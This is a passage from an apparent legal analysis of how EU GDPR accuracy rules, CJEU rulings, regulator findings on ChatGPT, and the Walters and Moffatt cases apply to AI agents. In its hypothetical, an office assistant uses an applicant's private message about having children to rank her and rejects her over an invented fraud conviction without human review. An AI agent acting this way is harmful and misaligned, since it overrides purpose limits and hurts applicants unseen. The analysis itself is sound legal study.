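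Like the draft risk-management standard, the Code requires criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the provider to set and justify them. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament criticise the reliance on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results. The Commission has the power to evaluate models itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how providers must give the Commission access and how it appoints independent experts. How much this power achieves will depend on how often the Commission uses it and how well any test can predict an agent's behaviour in real use.

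Article 55 binds the model's provider, but many of an agent's risks come from how someone else sets it up. Samwald and colleagues state that the Code is relevant only for models, not systems, though a provider should consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate its model. A model's developer can foresee that customers will connect agents to mailboxes, but it cannot know that one employer's mailbox contains a message about an applicant's plans to have children. A seller that builds its assistant on another company's model has no duty under Article 55 to check whether a customer's mailbox contains such messages.

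The largest gap is that Article 55 covers only systemic risks. If the office assistant loses an invoice or leaves an oven on, the harm may be serious for the customer but is unlikely to spread across the EU. Unfair treatment of job applicants is harder to classify, because thousands of employers might use assistants built on the same model, and the definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and much older and simpler recruitment software can also discriminate.

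Article 55 therefore does little for an applicant who loses an interview because the assistant recorded the wrong degree, even if the model's provider tested carefully for loss of control. The AI Act's high-risk rules may eventually require the assistant to make fewer such errors. Until then, she can rely more directly on the GDPR, which already requires the employer to keep accurate data about her.

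## The EU Court of Justice on when personal data are accurate

Under the AI Act, a system's accuracy depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, whereas under the GDPR, the accuracy of personal data depends on the purpose of the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has explained how purpose affects accuracy in cases about an exam script and a register of refugees. In a case about Google, it decided who has to prove an error. None of these cases involved AI, but an AI office assistant that handles job applications creates similar records.

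### What the GDPR requires

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". Article 16 gives people a matching right to rectification. A job applicant, for example, can have inaccurate data about her corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of her own. Under Article 5(2), the controller is responsible for complying with the accuracy principle and must be able to demonstrate that it does.

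Article 16 of the GDPR mentions the purposes of processing only in its sentence on incomplete data. In *VP contre Országos Idegenrendészeti Főigazgatóság* (2025), better known as *Deldits*, the CJEU nevertheless read the whole article in the light of Article 5(1)(d), so the purpose also helps determine whether data are inaccurate. The court added that Article 16 gives effect to a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A member state can restrict that right only through legislation that meets the GDPR's conditions.

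The purpose of a record affects how much detail it needs. "Lives in Lyon" may be enough for an employer that wants to know whether an applicant could commute, but an employer that wants to post her a contract needs her full address.

### A wrong exam answer can be accurate data

The leading case on how purpose affects accuracy is the CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam in 2009 and asked the professional body that set it for all the personal data it held about him. The body sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner refused to investigate his complaint. The Irish Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether exam answers could be personal data.

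Accuracy came up because the data protection commissioner and the Irish government objected to the consequences of treating exam answers as personal data. A candidate would gain a right to rectification and might try to use it to improve his answers after the exam.

The CJEU held that the script was personal data but that Nowak could not use the right in this way. Accuracy depends on the purpose for which the controller collected the data, and an exam board collects answers to find out what a candidate knows at the time of the exam. The candidate's mistakes help show this, so a script that faithfully preserves them is accurate.

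The judges also said that such data could be inaccurate or incomplete, for example if the board mixed up two scripts and attributed one candidate's answers to another, if it lost part of a script, or if an examiner's comments failed to record what the examiner thought. Those comments are the candidate's personal data too, because the definition covers opinions and assessments as well as objective facts.

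*Nowak* concerned the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, and the Supreme Court had not asked the CJEU about accuracy as such. But the CJEU later relied on the same reasoning under the GDPR in *Deldits*, which gives that reasoning firmer authority.

### Gender in a refugee register

VP, an Iranian national, obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of their transgender identity. Medical certificates stated that VP's gender identity was male, but the asylum authority registered VP as female. In 2022, VP asked the authority to correct this under Article 16. It refused because VP had not provided proof of gender reassignment surgery. Hungarian law had no procedure for recognising a change of gender identity, so a Budapest court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR itself required the correction and what proof the authority could demand.

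The CJEU again started with the purpose of the data. Hungarian law gave the register five purposes, including establishing refugee status, deciding entitlement to benefits and identifying the person. The judges focused on identification. If the authority recorded gender for that purpose, the entry seemed to refer to the gender VP lived in, not the one assigned at birth, and would then have been wrong from the day an official made it. The CJEU left the final check to the Budapest court.

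The authority could ask for relevant, sufficient and reasonable evidence, but never for proof of surgery. A medical certificate could be enough, according to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025).

In both cases, an entry's meaning depended on its purpose, so nobody could judge whether it was true without knowing that purpose. An answer in an exam script means "the candidate wrote this", and "female" in an identity register means "this person lives as a woman". *Deldits* also shows that one set of records can have several purposes, and that a court may have to find the one that explains a particular entry. This matters for an agent whose memory holds notes from many tasks.

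The method leaves room for disputes about the purpose. Hungary's government had argued for the gender assigned at birth. A private company has even more freedom to describe its own purposes, because no statute lists them. Hungarian courts have since rejected a transgender woman's attempt to use *Deldits* to challenge her entry in the civil register. In March 2026, the CJEU (2026) held in a Bulgarian case that a member state must allow its citizens to amend such entries if they have moved to another EU country. It based that ruling on free movement, so the case did little to clarify the accuracy principle.

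### Who has to prove the error

Two managers of an investment group asked Google to remove links to articles criticising the group from search results for their names. They said the articles contained false claims. Google replied that it did not know whether the claims were accurate. The German Federal Court of Justice asked whether the managers first had to obtain at least a provisional ruling against the website that published the articles.

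The CJEU's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022) summarises the judgment in *TU and RE v Google*, in which two managers asked Google to remove links to articles they said were inaccurate. The managers did not first need a court ruling against the publisher, but they had to show that a more than minor part of the articles was manifestly inaccurate, using evidence they could reasonably be expected to find. Google had to remove the links if the evidence was sufficient, but could keep them if the error was not obvious, in which case the managers could turn to a data protection authority or a court. Google did not have to investigate the facts itself, but it had to add a warning to its results once it knew of legal proceedings about the articles' accuracy.

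This is hard to reconcile with Article 5(2), which requires the controller to demonstrate compliance. The CJEU explained that a search engine has limited responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The search engine did not write the articles, and if it had to investigate every complaint, it might simply remove lawful material that the public had good reason to read.

Ulgen (2023), in *Case C-460/20, TU, RE v. Google LLC (C.J.E.U.)*, criticises the judges for setting a high burden of proof without explaining how a person could meet it, which leaves search engines to interpret it. They also did not consider Article 18, which lets a person who contests the accuracy of data have the processing restricted while the controller checks. The Advocate General, who advises the court, would have required Google to seek the publisher's account where possible.

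An employer has a much weaker claim to this leniency. Its assistant wrote the summary, the applicant's CV is in its files, and the public has no interest in reading a false account of her career. *Deldits* also points towards a lighter burden for the applicant, because the judges took the phrase "relevant and sufficient" evidence from the Google case but did not repeat the requirement that the error be manifest.

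The most plausible rule combines the two duties. The applicant identifies the mistake and supplies the evidence she can reasonably be expected to have, such as a degree certificate. The employer then checks and corrects its records. If the dispute reaches an authority, the employer must show that it took reasonable steps to keep its data accurate, which will be difficult if it kept no log of which documents the assistant read.

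### Facts, opinions and inferences

These rulings suggest that a controller can test accuracy by identifying why it holds an item of data, working out what the item means in that context, and comparing that meaning with the facts at the relevant time. The purpose helps to interpret the data but does not excuse a false statement. An employer that wrongly recorded "no degree" for an applicant could not defend the entry by arguing that it would have rejected the applicant anyway.

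The method works best for facts. In the Google case, the judges distinguished factual assertions, which people can prove or disprove, from value judgments, which they cannot. A job applicant therefore cannot use Article 16 to have "unconvincing in interview" changed to "convincing", but she can object if the recruiter made that comment about somebody else or never made it.

Inferences are harder, and none of these rulings decides how to treat inferences made by a machine. Some inferences are claims about existing facts. If the assistant infers from an applicant's surname that she speaks Polish, that is either true or false, even though the assistant guessed. Others are predictions or assessments, such as "likely to leave within two years" or "unreliable".

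| Entry in the applicant's file | What would make it inaccurate |
|---|---|
| "Has no degree" | She has one |
| "The recruiter found her unconvincing" | The recruiter thought otherwise, or meant another applicant |
| "Speaks Polish", inferred from her surname | She does not speak it |
| "Likely to leave within two years" | Unsettled; probably a false or incomplete factual basis |

The last entry is only weakly comparable to an examiner's comment. An examiner can form one opinion and write down another by mistake, but the assistant's prediction usually has no separate judgment behind it that the employer could check it against. An employer might still use the comparison to argue that the entry is accurate as long as the file shows the prediction the assistant really made, but then almost any prediction would be accurate by definition.

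It seems better to examine the facts behind the prediction. The German court in the Google case thought that the lawfulness of a value judgment based on factual claims could depend on how far those claims were true. Suppose the assistant calls an applicant unreliable because she left two jobs within a year, but both were fixed-term contracts that ended on schedule. She can prove that the assistant misunderstood why she left, even though she cannot prove that she is reliable.

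*Nowak* gives little support for the stronger claim that a prediction is inaccurate whenever the method behind it predicts badly, because it then fails to serve its purpose. A badly designed exam would still produce accurate records of what candidates wrote, even if their marks were a poor measure of their ability. An applicant with a poor prediction based on true facts will probably have to rely on other rules, such as discrimination law or the GDPR's fairness requirement.

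The applicant also has to know that the prediction exists. In *Nowak*, the CJEU explained that people have a right of access to their data partly so that they can check it and demand corrections. The employer may object that the way its assistant scores people is a trade secret. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, an overview of rulings from 2025, reports that a controller who raises such an objection, for instance about a credit assessment algorithm, must give the material to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. According to Bion's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access*, a controller can resist a request made only to manufacture a compensation claim. An applicant who wants to check her file, however, is using the right as intended.

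### A summary, a trait and a note in memory

Suppose the employer gives applicants a short bookkeeping test and has the assistant summarise each application. One applicant calculates the tax on an invoice incorrectly. If the summary reports her mistake, it is accurate for the same reason that Nowak's script was. If the assistant confuses her with another applicant of the same name and reports a mistake that he made, the summary of her application is inaccurate.

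Omissions are harder to judge because every summary leaves things out, but the purpose of the summary helps show which ones matter. If an employer wants to compare qualifications, a summary that omits a candidate's foreign degree is incomplete, and she can have the degree added, though she probably could not insist on adding her hobbies.

The same words can become inaccurate when they are used for a different purpose. Suppose a job applicant's CV gives the wrong year for her degree. A summary that reports what the CV says is a correct record of her application. If the employer hires her and an AI assistant copies the year into her personnel file as a fact, the entry is wrong, even though she made the original mistake.

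Suppose the assistant infers from the applicant's emails that she is "disorganised" and adds this to the summary. She cannot disprove it outright, but the employer can make the inference easier to check by having the assistant record its grounds, such as "replied to two of three emails after the deadline". She can then point out that one deadline was a public holiday. With only the label "disorganised", she has nothing to contest, and the employer has very little with which to demonstrate accuracy under Article 5(2).

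Information in the assistant's memory can become outdated. A note that an applicant "cannot work weekends" may be true in March but false by September, when her childcare arrangements have changed. A note that she "said in March that she could not work weekends" remains true, but the assistant could still mislead a manager by relying on it in September without checking. Recording dates and sources therefore helps, but the employer still has to keep the information up to date where its use requires this.

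The employer may also have to delete the note. In *Nowak*, the judges thought that an exam board would in principle no longer need identifiable scripts once the exam procedure had ended and nobody could challenge the result. By analogy, an employer would need a specific reason to keep notes on rejected applicants after the time for complaints has passed. Agents with memory, however, keep details by default because they might be useful to users later.

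Correcting one entry may not be enough. If the assistant has already used "no degree" to rank the applicant, her position on the list still reflects the error. The ranking is also information about her, so the employer should have the assistant redo it using the corrected facts.

### Whether "any task" can be a purpose

All of this assumes the employer has a definite purpose, such as filling a bookkeeping job. If it instead tells applicants that it will use their data for "any task" its assistant may perform, the first step of the method gives no answer.

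An applicant scores 62% on a spreadsheet test and gets the job. Two years later, a manager asks the assistant who could take over the accounts, and it reports that the employee is weak at spreadsheets. The GDPR refers to the purposes for which data "are processed", which points to judging accuracy by the actual use. The score is an accurate record of the test, but the assistant's new statement about the employee's present ability may be false. Judging accuracy by possible uses would not give sensible results. If data had to be accurate for every possible use, the score would be inaccurate as soon as it might mislead someone. If it were enough for the data to suit some possible use, the score would be accurate forever, because it correctly records an old test.

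A court could therefore still judge accuracy task by task. But the employer might have broken another rule before accuracy became an issue. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. The 1995 directive that the CJEU quotes in *Nowak* had the same requirement.

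A purpose of "any task" is explicit, but it is difficult to see what it specifies. No later use could be incompatible with it, so the ban on incompatible use would have no effect. Controllers may also collect only data that are relevant to their purpose, and may keep them in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. If the purpose covers everything, all data could be relevant and controllers could keep them in that form indefinitely. An interpretation that leaves so many rules without effect is unlikely to be right.

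The main counterargument is that a general tool does not need a single purpose. Employers already use email and word processors for every kind of work, and nobody concludes that their purposes are unspecified. This is a good reply for the seller, because "any task" in an advertisement describes what the assistant can do, and the GDPR does not forbid the sale of versatile software. It is a poor reply for the employer, which must still decide why it is processing applicants' data. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, the slogan gives the product a very wide purpose, but under the GDPR it probably does not give the employer a valid one.

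The employer can have more than one purpose, as the Hungarian register did. It could specify recruitment, payroll and scheduling, for example, and have the assistant label each note with the purpose for which it collected the information. The software could then keep recruitment notes out of unrelated tasks unless the new use was compatible. Without such limits, the software may fetch any stored note that looks useful as part of its ordinary operation. When the assistant ranked an applicant using a private message about her hope of having children, it moved information from one context to another without anyone deciding that this was allowed. The message may have been accurate, so the problem falls under purpose limitation rather than the accuracy principle.

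A recent ruling gives this view some indirect support. Latvian law required companies to make shareholders' personal details available online, where anyone could download them in bulk. The shareholders complained that nobody could restrict how others used the data once they were public. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), the CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such unconditional access, even when it serves an aim of general interest such as preventing money laundering. The ruling suggests that a legitimate aim does not justify leaving personal data open to every later use. However, the case concerned public disclosure rather than an employer's internal files, and the court did not decide how specific a purpose must be.

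Purpose limitation and the right to rectification work well enough when the assistant's errors are in summaries and notes, because the employer can open and correct these. When a model generates a false statement afresh each time somebody asks, there is no stored entry to correct, and people who have complained about chatbots have run into this difficulty.

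## False statements by chatbots: privacy complaints, a libel suit and an airline's refund

Noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has brought two GDPR complaints against OpenAI over false answers from ChatGPT, and both are still undecided. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a libel suit over a false chatbot answer. A tribunal in British Columbia found an airline liable for negligence and ordered it to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's mistake.

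### A wrong birth date and an invented murder

Noyb filed its first complaint with the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed that he was the complainant, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him. When he asked OpenAI to stop this, the company said it could not. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but this would also have blocked all other information about him. OpenAI also did not disclose what data had led to the wrong date. Noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) quotes OpenAI as calling factual accuracy in language models "an area of active research".

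The Austrian authority tried to settle the case between the two sides, then decided that it did not fall to Austria alone. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI's European establishment, passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. In late October 2026, noyb's list of AI cases still showed it as pending.

The other complaint concerns a much more harmful answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, and it was roughly right about the age gap between them. When he complained to OpenAI, the company sent a standard reply.

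noyb (2025) took his case to the Norwegian authority in March 2025. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples, until its answers about Holmen were accurate. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data, and suggested a fine. OpenAI said the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. Noyb accepts that web search may make a repeat less likely, but points out that the original conversation still exists.

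Noyb tried to keep the complaint in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly handled sales. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took the lead anyway, and noyb listed the case as pending in late November 2026. The Irish authority will therefore shape the outcome of both complaints, but it has revealed little about its views on accuracy. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which reviews five years of its work on AI, has sections on subjects including transparency, children's data and automated decisions, but none on accuracy.

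The Irish authority may first have to decide whether the murder story is personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether an invented statement appears fictional or factual. If a user asks for a fairy tale in which Holmen slays a dragon, nobody will take the result as information about him. The murder story, however, reads like a news report and answers a factual question. The GDPR also gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, which would make little sense if a false statement about a named person could not be personal data. This counts against an objection OpenAI could raise, that the model made the story up and so held no such information about Holmen.

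### What accuracy a chatbot owes

European regulators addressed this question in general terms in May 2024, when a ChatGPT taskforce set up by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, published its preliminary views. The taskforce acknowledged that OpenAI processes data to train ChatGPT and not necessarily to provide facts, and that a model that works with probabilities can make things up. But it expected that users would take the answers as facts, and it concluded that the accuracy principle applies regardless of how the technology works.

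After a consultation in 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office took the position that how accurate a model's output must be depends on what the model is used for. A model that suggests storylines to game designers may attach invented facts to real people. One that summarises customers' complaints for a company needs to be accurate, because the company will act on the summaries. The regulator expects developers to tell users how accurate a model is, and to prevent or discourage uses for which it is not accurate enough.

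Canadian regulators have since examined ChatGPT in detail under a test much like the EU Court of Justice's purpose test. Under Canadian federal law, personal information must be as accurate as its intended use requires. The federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has retired, and published their findings in May 2026.

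The regulators assessed accuracy against what OpenAI allowed people to do with ChatGPT, rather than against OpenAI's stated purpose of developing models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word. Almost any fluent answer would be accurate enough for that purpose. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026-IR-01* (2026), a wedding speech requires less accuracy than an assessment of a job or housing application, where a false statement could do significant harm to the applicant. OpenAI's policies prohibited automating such decisions without human review but allowed people to use ChatGPT in making them.

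This approach gives a general-purpose product a duty of accuracy without setting a single required level. The Canadian regulators expected OpenAI to tell users enough to judge whether an answer was accurate enough for their purpose, not to make every answer correct. They found that it had not told users enough. Apart from tests for false criminal allegations, the company had never measured how accurate the two models were about people. It cited a study that put ChatGPT's error rate at 3%, but that study tested only summaries of documents given to the model. For other kinds of question, OpenAI's own tests had found between 20% and 50% of answers inaccurate.

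Three of the four regulators found a breach of the accuracy rules. Quebec's regulator made no finding, because the duty there applies only when an organisation uses information to make a decision about someone, and there was no evidence that ChatGPT had done so. British Columbia's law has a similar limit, so its regulator found a breach only for outputs that somebody used in such a decision or that reached another organisation.

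The federal regulator considers the accuracy issue conditionally resolved, partly because OpenAI now publishes test results. OpenAI's models averaged 41% accuracy when answering a set of questions about people without web access. GPT-5-Thinking, a later model, did much better on a different test in which it wrote biographies of notable people. About 3.7% of its claims were wrong without web access and 1.0% with it.

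Even these low error rates add up over a biography. If a biography contains 30 claims and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.963³⁰, or about 68%, without web access and 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, with it. Most of these errors will be minor. Notable people are the easiest case because so much reliable material about them exists, so the results may not carry over to someone like Holmen.

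### The Italian fine that did not survive

Italy's authority is the only one of these regulators to have fined OpenAI over ChatGPT's accuracy. Its investigation began in March 2023, after a bug exposed some users' conversation titles to others, and ended with Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Chiara (2025) lists the accuracy principle among the many GDPR provisions the authority found OpenAI had breached, along with those on transparency and the legal basis for processing.

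The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Its judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), was based on which country's authority had jurisdiction. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that the court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. The annulment is therefore not evidence that OpenAI complied with the accuracy principle. But it leaves regulators without a court ruling on what the principle requires of a chatbot, which makes the two cases in Ireland more important.

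### Warnings, filters and retraining

OpenAI has used several measures against false statements. Regulators disagree with the company, and to some extent with each other, about how well each one works.

The easiest precaution is a warning. ChatGPT has long displayed the words "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The Canadian regulators found this inadequate because it appeared in small grey type below the prompt box, away from the answer. Users often could not check an answer, because GPT-3.5 never gave sources and GPT-4 gave them only sometimes. Asking the model again did not help much either. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and confidently repeated the claim when the investigators queried it.

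A clearer warning would have partly met the Canadian regulators' concerns, which focused on what users knew. It would do less under the GDPR. The EU taskforce considered warnings useful for transparency but not sufficient for accuracy. A lawyer for noyb, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, likewise said that "you can't just spread false information" and then add a small disclaimer.

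OpenAI's best counterargument relies on the purpose test. If an entry's meaning depends on its purpose, a prominent warning might turn "Holmen murdered his sons" into "this is a plausible guess about Holmen", which would be accurate because the model did produce that guess. But this reasoning would make every output accurate by definition. It also ignores how people use the product. A warning can reasonably lower the accuracy users expect when they want story ideas, but somebody who asks who Holmen is wants the truth. The warning also does not protect Holmen from the effects of what his neighbours believe.

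When someone asks OpenAI for a correction, the company first checks that the information relates to that person, that ChatGPT produces it and that it is false. It may then try to fine-tune the model. If this fails, it puts the person's name or another identifier on a blocklist, and a filter stops ChatGPT from answering prompts about that identifier or displaying it. The Canadian regulators accepted that blocking might sometimes be the only workable alternative to correction, because OpenAI cannot guarantee that a model will never repeat an error.

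However, OpenAI does not correct or block a statement if it cannot verify whom it concerns, which is a particular problem for people with common names. In a case settled by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, OpenAI explained that it has no index of the people in its training data (*Record of Amicable Resolution*, 2025). The company could search the data for an exact email address, but this would not find everything about the person who used it.

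Blocking a name also removes true information, as Schrems objected. OpenAI has since told the Canadian regulators that it can block individual details about a public figure and leave the rest, which sounds like what Schrems asked for in 2024. If this works reliably, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the GDPR's requirement to take "every reasonable step" does not include it, and harder still to justify giving a private person like Holmen a lesser remedy.

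Blocking a name could cause a different problem for an agent. Suppose a job applicant has asked the developer of the office assistant's model to block false claims about her, and the developer blocks her name. The assistant may then be unable to summarise her application. If it leaves her off the shortlist without telling the recruiter, she loses her chance of an interview because her name was blocked.

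Retraining comes closest to a real correction but is the least certain. OpenAI says it cannot currently make a model unlearn specific information, because training adjusts billions of parameters and the model stores no separate copy of each fact. The company now masks many personal details before training, which should make new models less likely to repeat private information or false rumours. Masking may not prevent inventions like the murder story, which a model can produce even if no training document contained it.

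Under OpenAI's newest measure, the company can respond to a correction request by steering the model towards searching the web, rather than relying only on its training data, whenever someone asks about the person concerned. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), this lets the model use current public information in its answer. The federal regulator accepted that the new measure, together with blocking and refusals, gives people an adequate way to get errors corrected. The combination seems sensible, though search helps least when there is little about a person online or when what is there is false.

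### Walters v OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint in a case involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, an American radio host and a spokesman for the foundation, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for libel in Georgia.

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing partly that its terms warned users that ChatGPT invents facts. The judge refused in January 2024 (Ballard Spahr, 2024). In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds.

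The first was that the answer had no defamatory meaning for the person who read it. Riehl had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings and knew that chatbots invent things. According to the think tank AEI, ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link he had given it and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed. He sat on the foundation's board and found the claim suspicious. Within 90 minutes he knew it was false (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). The judge held that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the answer as fact.

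Under this reasoning, warnings matter legally, but only as part of the evidence about what a reader would have understood. The most useful warnings were about the request itself. A user who had seen only a general notice and knew nothing about the foundation might well have believed the same answer.

The second ground was that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault. He had to prove at least negligence, but he offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge rejected this argument because it would have made OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took. Walters was a public figure, so he also had to show by clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that they probably were,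 and he could not do so, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025).

Finally, Walters had not shown that he suffered any damage. Riehl never published the claim.

The judgment is from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts. Few other American cases have reached a decision on the facts. Microsoft's Bing confused the technologist Jeffery Battle with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name, but his case went to arbitration, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had said he was at the attack on the US Capitol, and they settled within months.

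In September 2025, Germany's Hamburg Regional Court took a stricter approach when xAI's chatbot, Grok, falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received public funding. The court treated the claim as xAI's own and issued a preliminary injunction that banned the company from repeating it. An injunction of this kind does not require proof of negligence or loss, the points on which Walters failed. The two cases therefore ended differently as much because the claimants asked for different things as because the courts regard chatbots differently.

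### Moffatt v Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death, and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which did not allow the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund, but did not get it.

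Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, including a chatbot, told customers. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

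The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that the statement was untrue and that the airline had made it carelessly. Moffatt also had to show that relying on the statement was reasonable and had led to a financial loss. The tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all of this. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees.

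The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not set a technical standard for how often a chatbot may be wrong or how an airline should test one, and Air Canada offered little evidence about how its chatbot worked. The legal standard of reasonable care was still easy to apply, because the chatbot was meant to explain policies the airline had written. The ruling is a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other tribunals or courts.

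### Why the airline lost and OpenAI won

The facts of the two cases suggest a narrower explanation for their outcomes than a general rule that a company is liable for what a single-purpose chatbot says but not for what a general-purpose one says.

| | *Walters v OpenAI* | *Moffatt v Air Canada* |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of the false answer | A journalist who had good reason to doubt it | A customer who had no reason to doubt it |
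| Person who sued | The subject of the answer | The reader |
| Correct information | In a court document ChatGPT could not open | In the airline's own fare policy |
| Warnings | Repeated, some about this request | A link to the correct policy |
| Proven loss | None | C$650.88 |

The range of subjects each chatbot covered affected several of these points, but only indirectly. An airline that answers questions about its own fares invites customers to rely on the answers, and can check them against its policy. OpenAI could not have checked in advance every statement ChatGPT might make about every lawsuit. If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT about the fare instead, OpenAI could have argued that it had no special knowledge of Air Canada's policies and had warned users to verify important information.

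The cases also differed in ways unrelated to breadth. If Riehl had believed the answer and published it, and Walters had been an unknown accountant who lost his job, OpenAI would have lost its arguments about the reader and the damage. Walters would not have needed to meet the stricter test for public figures, but he would still have had to show what OpenAI should have done differently. Air Canada might have won if the chatbot's answer to Moffatt had included a warning that it had no access to the current fare rules.

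### An agent that acts on its own false statement

In both cases, a person read the false statement and then decided what to do, whereas an agent can generate a false statement and act on it before anyone reads it.

Suppose the office assistant is screening an applicant and falsely writes in its notes that she has a fraud conviction. At the next step, it treats the note as fact and rejects her by email without giving a reason.

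OpenAI's main argument in *Walters* would do little to help the seller here, because nobody had the chance to read the statement and doubt it before it caused harm. The employer may have seen a warning, but the applicant did not, and the warning had no effect on what the assistant did. However, the applicant may have no libel claim, because libel requires someone other than the claimant to receive the statement, and nobody has read the assistant's notes. She would have to rely on negligence or privacy law instead, and a negligence claim for a lost job opportunity could also be difficult.

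If the assistant sends its reasons to the recruiter, a person is again reading its output, and the seller can point to its warnings. How much those warnings protect the seller should depend on what it promised. Employers buy agents to avoid doing the work themselves, so a seller that advertises unattended screening can hardly argue that a reasonable recruiter would repeat every search.

The applicant could also identify more easily than Walters what a careful company would have done. The seller could have made the assistant find a source before recording a criminal conviction, compare the applicant's date of birth with that of the convicted person, or hold the rejection until a recruiter approved it. OpenAI's dots already have an automatic check of this kind, so a claimant could argue that such checks are normal practice. A seller would have a better defence if it included them, and an employer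 would have a worse one if it switched them off.

A statement's status under privacy law can also change when someone acts on it. Quebec's regulator made no finding against ChatGPT because there was no evidence that it had made decisions about people, but rejecting an applicant is clearly such a decision. Under the GDPR, the employer should correct the note and reconsider her application, just as it should redo a ranking based on a wrong entry.

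*Moffatt* applies fairly easily to an agent that a company uses to serve its own customers. If an airline's agent promises a refund, the airline is responsible for the promise, and it makes little difference whether the agent also fills in the refund form. *Moffatt* is harder to apply to an agent that works for the passenger. If a passenger's personal agent wrongly concludes that Air Canada gives refunds after travel and buys a full-price ticket, the airline has made no false statement, so *Moffatt* provides no claim against it.

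The passenger could sue the agent's developer, which would reply that it had warned users about mistakes and had no control over the airline's policy. This is a reasonable defence if the agent showed the passenger its reasoning and asked for approval. It is weaker if the developer let the agent spend money without reading the policy page, since that page was one click away and the passenger had no chance to doubt the answer. The breadth of the product would then matter less than it did for ChatGPT, because even though the developer could not have known every airline's rules in advance, it could have designed the agent to look them up before paying.

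## Defective software under the EU Product Liability Directive

An agent that buys the wrong plane ticket costs its user money, but one that controls a freezer or a heating system can also damage property or injure somebody. EU law on that second kind of harm is about to change. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage that their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. It also makes clear that software is a product, which lawyers disputed under the 1985 directive it replaces, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

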